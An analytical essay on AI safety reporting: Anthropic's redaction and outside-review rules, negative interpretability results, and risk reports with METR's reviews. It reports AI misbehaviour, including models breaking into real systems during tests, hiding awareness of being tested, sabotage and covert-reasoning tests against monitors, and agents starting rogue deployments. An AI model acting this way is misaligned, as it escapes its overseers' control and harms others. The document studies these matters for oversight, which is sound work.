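Anthropic uses the first two substitutes, notices and confidential reviewers, for its risk reports, its periodic public accounts of the dangers of its models. The rules are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic lists four reasons it may remove material from the public version: to comply with the law or contracts, to protect intellectual property, to keep people from using the information to cause harm, or to protect someone's privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to "aim to give a brief justification", though it warns that many of these justifications will be very general. It also promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version misleads readers.

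A report is "significantly redacted" if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, so that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with Anthropic. Under this definition, removing a single number could count as significant redaction, while removing fifty pages about computer hardware might not. This is a good test because it depends on what readers can work out rather than on how much text is removed.

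External review is compulsory only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up to about twice its earlier rate, probably because AI is doing the research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review at any time. Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews beyond this minimum. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has already reviewed one of Anthropic's reports.

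Reviewers must have expertise in testing AI for dangerous abilities and behaviour, including how such tests can mislead. Their organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on work from companies like it. The individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice.

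Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They have to assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and what would reduce the risk. They also have to judge how extensive the redactions are, whether the stated reasons for them are sound, whether they are fairly balanced against the public's interest in knowing, and whether any hidden material matters to the reviewers' disagreements with Anthropic. That last judgement is especially useful because if a disagreement depends on a redacted passage, readers know that the public version is not enough to go on.

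These are unusually detailed rules, but Anthropic makes most of the decisions that bring them into force.

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to remove a passage | Anthropic | The four grounds, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive |
| Whether a model is highly capable | Anthropic | A fairly specific definition, which still requires guessing how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help |
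| Whether a report is significantly redacted | The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Trust | Any one of them is enough, and employees can object |
| Who reviews the report | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The rules on expertise and conflicts of interest |
| What reviewers must keep secret | Anthropic, through a confidentiality agreement | Reviewers may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct |

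The largest gap comes from requiring outside review only when a model is highly capable. Anthropic could heavily redact a report on a model that might help terrorists make a biological weapon, and no outside review would be required as long as the model could not automate AI research. The company may have wanted to save a slow and untested procedure for the most dangerous systems, and it does describe the whole practice as an experiment. But readers need a reviewer for any kind of serious danger when they can't check the conclusion themselves.

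Timing is another weakness. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of that. The reviewers may therefore finish a month after the company has acted. Anthropic hopes that the review will eventually be done before the board and the Trust consider the report. Anthropic may also divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, and then perhaps none of them will see the whole argument.

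Only someone who has read the redacted passages can judge whether they are significant. Until a review begins, nearly everyone who has read them works for Anthropic or helps govern it. Anthropic could fix this cheaply by showing every unredacted report to one outside reader, whose only task would be to decide whether the public version is significantly redacted.

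## How to report negative results and changes of direction

If nobody writes up a failure, it is usually forgotten when the people who remember it move on, and another group may then spend a year finding that the same approach fails. Long-horizon research is especially prone to this. Everyone notices at the deadline when a short project has failed, but if a programme expects its result in 2040, its main method can fail in 2026 without any outsider being able to tell.

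A change of aim can be mistaken for progress. A group that announces a new agenda hasn't yet missed any of its new goals. If it changes its agenda every two years, it can look promising for two decades unless someone compares the old aims with the new ones.

Publishing only successes misleads other researchers. Suppose 20 groups try a method that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a good result by luck. The chance that at least one gets a good result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only the lucky groups publish, the literature will contain a success or two and no failures.

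### Why did the work stop?

When a method fails its own test, the report should state what result would have counted as success, when the team chose that criterion, and how much effort went into making the method work. It should also show that the test could have detected success. For example, if an auditing tool misses a planted fault that every other tool also misses, the fault may be too well hidden to reveal much about the tool.

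Sometimes a method works but a simpler one works better. Readers then need both methods' scores on the same data, the resources each needs to run, and how carefully the team tuned the simpler one. They also need to know about any job that only the more complicated method can do, or they will conclude that the more complicated method is useless.

Sometimes a group drops a goal because other work looks more urgent. That decision doesn't show whether the goal was achievable, so the report should describe how far the work got and what the same people are doing now. Anthropic's retired alignment goal shows how easily such a decision can obscure that a goal was partly missed.

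Researchers often change direction partly because the work failed and partly because their priorities changed. They will be tempted to publish only the second reason because it is easier to write.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A model processes its input by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers once hoped that each number, or neuron, would represent one recognisable thing. But some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons.

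A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these combinations. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of *x* and penalises the autoencoder for using many patterns at once, so most of the *f*s are zero. Researchers hope that each pattern, or "latent", corresponds to a concept that people can name. According to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic found more than 30 million of these patterns in one commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent".

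In spring 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and study their basic science. There were already warnings that the method lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that converting the loss into computing power was hard to do well, and guessed that the autoencoders could be useful anyway.

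Nanda's team tested that guess, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results as informal notes. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. The test was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a small Google model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with two new kinds. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as one that quoted a dangerous request and asked the model to rewrite it in capital letters.

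The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The other detectors could use only a few of the autoencoder's latents. Smith and colleagues expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector with few inputs is less likely to learn quirks of its training data.

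The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A detector with one latent couldn't even fit the training data. One with about 20 latents fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the probes' score by only 0.002 points on familiar prompts, but by nearly 0.05 on new ones. The autoencoder had apparently lost information that mattered for recognising unfamiliar attacks.

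Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They said this result alone would not have been enough for that decision. Other groups had found that autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering models and at making them forget dangerous knowledge. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had compared autoencoders with simple baselines on many other detection tasks and found no consistent advantage.

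Smith and colleagues were right to wait for more than one failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valuable technique would beat the baselines on half the tasks people try, and a mediocre one on 5%. One failure would lower a reader's confidence that the technique is valuable from 50% to about 34%. Four independent failures would lower it to about 7%. The real failures were not fully independent, because two of them involved similar detection tasks and shared two authors, so confidence should fall somewhat less.

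### Objections to the result

Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for autoencoders at detecting misuse of biology. Their detector used each latent's highest value in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. Smith and colleagues tried using the highest values too and found little benefit, perhaps because Gemma collects the relevant information near the end of a request. They also expected that a better probe that can use the whole prompt would remove the autoencoders' advantage, as it had in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments.

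A more serious objection is that the test favoured the baseline, a linear probe. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody is already looking for, whereas people wanted autoencoders partly to find problems nobody had thought of. An autoencoder exposed such a problem in an early version of the DeepMind team's experiment. One of its most useful latents responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably also helped the probe and so made the autoencoders look relatively worse.

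Smith and colleagues reported this themselves, adding that Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without an autoencoder. The objection still seems right about the experiment's limits. The result is strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect a known kind of harm, but much weaker evidence about their use for exploration. A contest to find faults that another team has hidden would test exploration more fairly. Anthropic had already run such a contest, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools.

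The team also admitted that, in hindsight, it was unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should have won, because "harmful intent" might not break down into a few simple concepts. It would have been better to settle this before the experiment, since failure is weaker evidence against a real method when an ideal one might also fail. But the team did publish its original prediction, so readers can see that it was wrong.

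Evidence since then has mostly counted against the autoencoders, or at least against the way people measured them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. A group that reported only its reconstruction scores could have shown steady progress while finding very few real features.

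Kantamneni and colleagues also revised their own more hopeful post from a few months earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called the new results "substantially more negative". The researchers had repeatedly found promising results that vanished once they looked for a stronger baseline, and they admitted that they had "really wanted SAEs to win". Researchers who want a method to succeed have little reason to look hard for something that beats it, so a negative result from its supporters deserves extra weight.

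### When an abandoned approach comes back

Smith and colleagues said they might return to autoencoders if they found an important and tractable research direction, or if someone made significant progress on the method's main flaws. Giving these conditions is better than giving none, but they leave a lot to judgement. They could have said, for example, that they would return if a detector using 20 latents matched a linear probe on new jailbreaks.

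The need for such conditions became clearer in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to give up on individual neurons. Cammarata had once believed in superposition himself. He now thinks that its most famous examples came from an old image model whose design made its later layers overflow, and that weak tools made the problem look worse. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in the model's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) then found that neurons in language models could be described concisely and their behaviour predicted.

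Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his company would benefit if it were true. But if he is right, the field spent several years building tools to untangle something that was mostly not tangled. The early researchers could have written, "We will return to neurons if a better-designed network turns out to have readable ones," so that readers would have known which experiment to run.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

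In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems.

The 2027 goal has no test for whether it has been met. "Reliably", "most" and "problems" could each mean several things, and "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. As one possible test, Anthropic could list every serious kind of misbehaviour it confirmed in a year and count how many of them its interpretability tools had flagged before anyone noticed them by other means.

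A month before the essay, Anthropic had published a method for tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer. Even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

On 3 December 2026, the interpretability team announced a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main focus had been a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's thinking in less detail.

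Lindsey gives several reasons. Models have done harmful things to real people and systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this silent reasoning than earlier Claude models. Lindsey also says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text is going well.

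*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description, another tries to recover the activations from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the recovered version is close to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

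| What Anthropic had said | Position in December 2026 | Fair verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability will reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Tools that translate activations into text support monitors in everyday use, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence | Not yet met, with up to a year left on the generous reading |
| Interpretability will become an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years | The first of those dates is April 2030 | Too early to grade |
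| The team's main aim is to understand models fully | The team now gives priority to work with earlier benefits for safety | No longer the main aim |

The December change is consistent with the 2027 goal, which was to detect problems and doesn't require a full explanation of the model. If anything, the change moves the team closer to that goal. But it weakens the case for the more ambitious picture at the start of Amodei's essay, of an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

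The team seems to have changed direction partly to meet urgent needs and partly because full explanation was harder than it had hoped. If urgency was the main reason, a university group with no products to monitor might sensibly take over the old agenda, but if difficulty was, the group should first find out where the work got stuck.

DeepMind's team had moved in the same direction a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had relied on mediocre metrics and learned little in the first half of 2024. The two leading teams' similar conclusions are evidence that full explanation is hard, although the teams read each other's work and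 faced the same pressure to be useful soon. Cammarata's argument that networks are easier to read than anyone thought appeared only weeks before Anthropic's announcement. If it holds up, both teams may have reason to reconsider.

### John Wentworth's yearly plans

This kind of reporting does not require a large team. Since 2021, John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has published *The Plan*, a series of posts about his research strategy. His original plan was to clear up basic confusions about agency, such as what it means for a system to have goals, and then build an AI that learns human values. In his theoretical work, he looks for "natural latents", summaries of the world that very different minds should all arrive at. If such summaries exist, people might be able to find their own concepts inside an AI.

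In the 2024 update, Wentworth reported that he and his colleague David Lorell had spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor, hoping that even a crude version would teach them something. The attempt didn't work well and taught them very little, and they now considered the project a major mistake. Wentworth had also largely given up hope that the wider field would soon agree on a shared framework and speed up. He therefore put the chance of a good outcome below 50% and planned to do more of the work himself. He and Lorell thought they would need to be three or four times as productive to be on track.

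Few research groups publish anything as useful as that last estimate, which shows how far behind the work is as well as which direction it is moving. Wentworth also connects the changed belief to a changed plan, so readers can check whether one follows from the other. But he is reporting impressions of his own theory, which is a weakness. Readers who doubt that natural latents exist can see from the update that he is still interested in them, but they will need a theorem or a working product to be persuaded.

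### A procedure for reporting a change

A report on a failed or abandoned line of work can be short if it covers four things:

1. Restate the earlier claim in its original words, with the date. A paraphrase written after the failure tends to make the claim sound more modest than it was.
2. Say what happened. Give the numbers, the baseline and the amount of work, and say whether the method failed, lost to a simpler one or gave way to something more urgent. If several of these are true, say which mattered most.
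3. Say what the result changes about the path to a solution. If a safety plan relied on this method for one of its steps, name the step and what might replace it. If nothing in the plan changes, explain why the work was part of the plan.
4. Say what would revive the approach, specifically enough for a stranger to notice when it happens.

For DeepMind's autoencoders, the first entry would be the 2024 goal of scaling them to larger models, and the second would be the comparison with the linear probe. The third would be the conclusion that autoencoders had not provided a better way of detecting harmful intent, and that probes, which take little compute, could do that job for now. Researchers would also have to give up the hope that autoencoders would provide a complete list of a model's concepts, or wait for a different method that could. The fourth entry could be the 20-latent test suggested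 earlier.

Authors probably skip the third step most often. MIRI's 2020 statement about its undisclosed research, for example, gave other researchers little help with it.

### Why people don't do it

A negative result mostly benefits other people. Researchers spend weeks writing it up and get a paper that journal editors find less interesting, while their competitors save a year. A company that reports a dead end may help a rival, and one that has advertised its interpretability research to customers and recruits may not want to say that part of it failed. Charities have the worry about donors that Muehlhauser described in 2012.

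Researchers can also have an incentive to overstate negative results, because announcing that a popular method has failed attracts a lot of attention. Others who never tried the method may then abandon it. Smith and colleagues tried to prevent this by saying that autoencoders were not useless and that other people should still work on them. Even so, readers can easily conclude from a result about one model and one task that "autoencoders don't work".

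Making failures easier to report would help. The DeepMind team published its results as a collection of notes that it didn't think worth turning into a paper. This format suits failures because it takes less time and doesn't require a tidy story. Funders can help by asking for the four-part report before the grant begins, paying for the time it takes, and deciding on the next grant partly by how well the applicants explained their last failure. If a funder cuts off everyone who reports a failure, applicants will soon report only successes.

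Reporting a negative result may also hurt researchers less than they fear. Kantamneni, who had wanted the autoencoders to perform best and reported that they didn't, was one of the lead authors of Anthropic's translation tool about a year later.

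## What to report when AI systems are deployed before the problem is solved

A company that deploys a powerful model is claiming that the present risk is acceptable. A research agenda can support a request for funding, but it can't support this claim, because even a promising plan for the systems of 2030 doesn't show whether today's model might sabotage the company's research or help someone make a weapon.

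The company also has to keep renewing its claim about risk, because the claim can become false when it trains a new model, gives an old one more access to the company's computers, or discovers that a safeguard has not been working. This can happen even if the company releases nothing. AI companies use their best models internally to write code and produce training data, so a misaligned model could do damage before any customer sees it.

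### What a risk report must contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires each risk report to describe the situation on a stated date, no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every released model and any internal-only model that significantly adds to the risk from misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such an internal model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

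| Part | What Anthropic has to publish |
|---|---|
| Threat models | Which catastrophes it assesses, and how it chose them |
| Evidence | Test results and other evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour |
| Safeguards | The protections in place on the stated date, and how well they work |
| Remaining risk | The absolute risk left after safeguards, for each threat and overall |
| Risk and benefit | Whether the benefits justify the risks, and why |
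| Changes | Noteworthy departures from the practices in the last report, and decisions to start using new models internally |
| Roadmap | Changes to its safety goals, and any goals it missed |
| Plans | How it will keep watching for these risks and reducing them |

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic defines absolute risk as the risk the world would face if every AI developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's own systems add to the risk from everyone else's.

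A company can use a low marginal risk to excuse a high absolute one. If five companies had models that could each help a terrorist equally well, and one withdrew its model, the terrorist would switch to another. All five could truthfully report a marginal risk of almost zero, although together they had made the attack possible. The excuse works less well for misalignment, because a company's own model could sabotage its research however careless its rivals are.

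Anthropic accepts extra duties when it judges that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how much the comparison affected its conclusion, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, which they would otherwise only receive. Anthropic rated none of its main risks above "low" in either of its 2026 reports, so these duties have probably not applied yet.

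The comparison of risk with benefit is the hardest part to check. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company able to do various beneficial things. Anthropic did not say how much risk would have made the work fail.

### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic tried out the format for practice before it had to. An earlier version of its policy would have required a full argument about misalignment once its models passed a certain level of ability in AI research. The result was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Holden Karnofsky, who had pressed the Singularity Institute for evidence in 2011 and 2012, was one of its four main authors. The team called it a risk report instead of a safety case because they were describing the existing risk, without arguing that it was below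 a level fixed in advance.

They concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. By sabotage they meant misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the report itself, Anthropic (2025) bases this conclusion on three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
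- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

To test the second claim, researchers gave the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and checked whether a monitor detected the harmful one. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning at length, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. The researchers admitted that better prompting might have made the model more capable of sabotage.

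If the three claims are true, Opus 4 would struggle to carry out a long secret plan. The claims give less reassurance about a single harmful act, so Anthropic also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as corrupting the training data of later models or manipulating decisions inside a government. For each, it asked how much protection came from the model's limited abilities, the model's apparent goals and the company's chances of catching it. Anthropic was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of its secrets, which was also the route furthest from a catastrophe. It gave no probability for the overall risk because its staff could not agree on one.

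METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It listed nine minor problems and three significant ones, none serious enough to change that conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had listed 17 minor problems and six significant ones, and Anthropic had revised its report in response.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have to reason in writing to deceive anyone, and that people would notice. METR replied that the model might not need elaborate thought to keep quiet about a bad motive. Training could make this a habit, particularly if the model had been penalised for writing such thoughts down. METR also thought the model might recognise tests without mentioning them, which would weaken the evidence about its goals.

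METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not directly rewarded or punished the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic corrected its beliefs about its own training because an outsider asked, which is a strong argument for outside review.

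METR interviewed only one Anthropic employee to verify the company's answers, and it could not confirm Anthropic's estimates of the difference in computing power between its models. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, though it made no changes.

### A sound conclusion with weak evidence

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models remained below its threshold for automating AI research, and was relying on more subjective assessments than it liked. In that month's risk report, it called the risk from automated research "very low", citing a survey of how its staff used its models.

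METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took account of changes Anthropic was planning, but METR still did not think the conclusion had adequate support.

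Reviewers should more often distinguish between a conclusion and the argument for it. If METR had only endorsed the conclusion, Anthropic could have reused the same weak argument for its next model, for which the conclusion might have been false.

### The August 2026 report: ratings and argument

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary, points out that none of the report's ratings was higher than "low".

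| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

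In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. It raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August because of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

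This was a sensible decision, but the labels are too vague for readers to judge it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions. He would lean towards "medium" himself. If Anthropic gave a probability range for each label, he and the company could at least find out whether they disagree.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in special ones. It then divides each part into three factors, so the total is

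*R* = *p*₁*h*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*u*₃

Here *p* is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition and helps only if someone can estimate the factors.

Several of the estimates rest on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to reason and act without leaving visible signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. In an invented example, if the claim is true, there is a 1% chance of widespread hidden misalignment and safeguards would miss 10% of the harm, which multiplies to 0.1%. If the claim is false, the figures might be 20% and 90%, which gives 18%. For a reader who is 95% sure of the claim, the combined estimate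 is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 18%, or about 1%. That is about ten times the 0.1% estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong. Much of the evidence for the claim comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to manipulate.

The report also revealed that Anthropic was making heavy use of an unreleased system, Model 2, for its own work. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and the company said it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test based on problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders might never have heard of Model 2 if risk reports covered only released models.

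### What Anthropic admitted, and what critics said

Anthropic's admissions are more informative than its ratings. It disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors who helped train and test its models. About 50,000 people had access without these filters, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic used a model to search the exchanges, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

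This gap was already open when Anthropic published its February report, so the company went back and raised the February rating. It also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. The same inference applies to any safeguard that a company describes but has not recently checked.

Anthropic also admitted to problems in training. The models' written reasoning had leaked into the process that graded their work, in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model graded this way may learn to write reasoning that earns a high grade but does not show what drives its behaviour. METR had asked about this kind of pressure a year earlier. Anthropic wrote that it had believed almost all such leaks were fixed, but then found more. It had also trained several models on transcripts of an AI pretending to be aligned, because nobody had noticed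 that a filter was misconfigured.

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports, but he wrote that this one proved him wrong because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures it could have kept private. He found its safety arguments less convincing. Anthropic argues that it would probably notice a seriously misaligned model, but it discovered three real break-ins by its models only after similar events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test runs. He also doubts that ruling out eight specific routes to catastrophe is much evidence against routes nobody has thought of, and he finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main threat models.

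The Next Web criticises a change to Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to build one, but since May it has covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic said its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording fits the danger better. That may be true, but a company that changes a threshold when its models may be about to cross it should report the result under both versions.

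Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the report and gave it access to internal messages and documents. The model took 24 minutes and declared its conflict of interest. It judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. They are useful because they are specific, but a company's own model cannot replace an outside reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review but had not done so.

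Members of Congress wanted to know more about the break-ins. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Casar's office complained that the company had not fully explained which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents. A risk report could answer both questions without revealing anything dangerous.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

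OpenAI and Google DeepMind report mainly on individual models. OpenAI publishes a system card with each major release and judges the model against its Preparedness Framework, which defines "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind, which has a similar Frontier Safety Framework, publishes model cards and, for some of its most capable models, separate reports comparing them with the framework's danger levels.

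These frameworks can affect decisions. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. But reports tied to releases can leave out models that a company uses only internally, and they can come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards.

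A company that looks harder for failures and publishes more will appear worse than one that does neither, so readers should not conclude that Anthropic has the most failures.

METR has tried to examine several companies in the same way. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think the agents could have made them hard to shut down.

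This is the closest thing to a common risk report, but it does not show which company is safest. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could redact or anonymise its own information. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It disclosed all this and explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

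### What the law requires

Companies used to do most of this reporting voluntarily, but the law now requires some of it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Amendments agreed with the governor brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, and they can sign a code of practice to show that they comply.

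| Rule | What companies must publish | What goes only to regulators | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risk from internal use | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A safety framework similar to California's | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
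| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework, a full report on each model, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

California requires less than Anthropic's policy does. A company must summarise its risk assessments, but it does not have to rate the overall risk, compare it with the benefits or admit to missed goals. But the law is binding, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that redacts a document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

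California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests probably did not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the models were attacking other people's systems. The public learned of the break-ins because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

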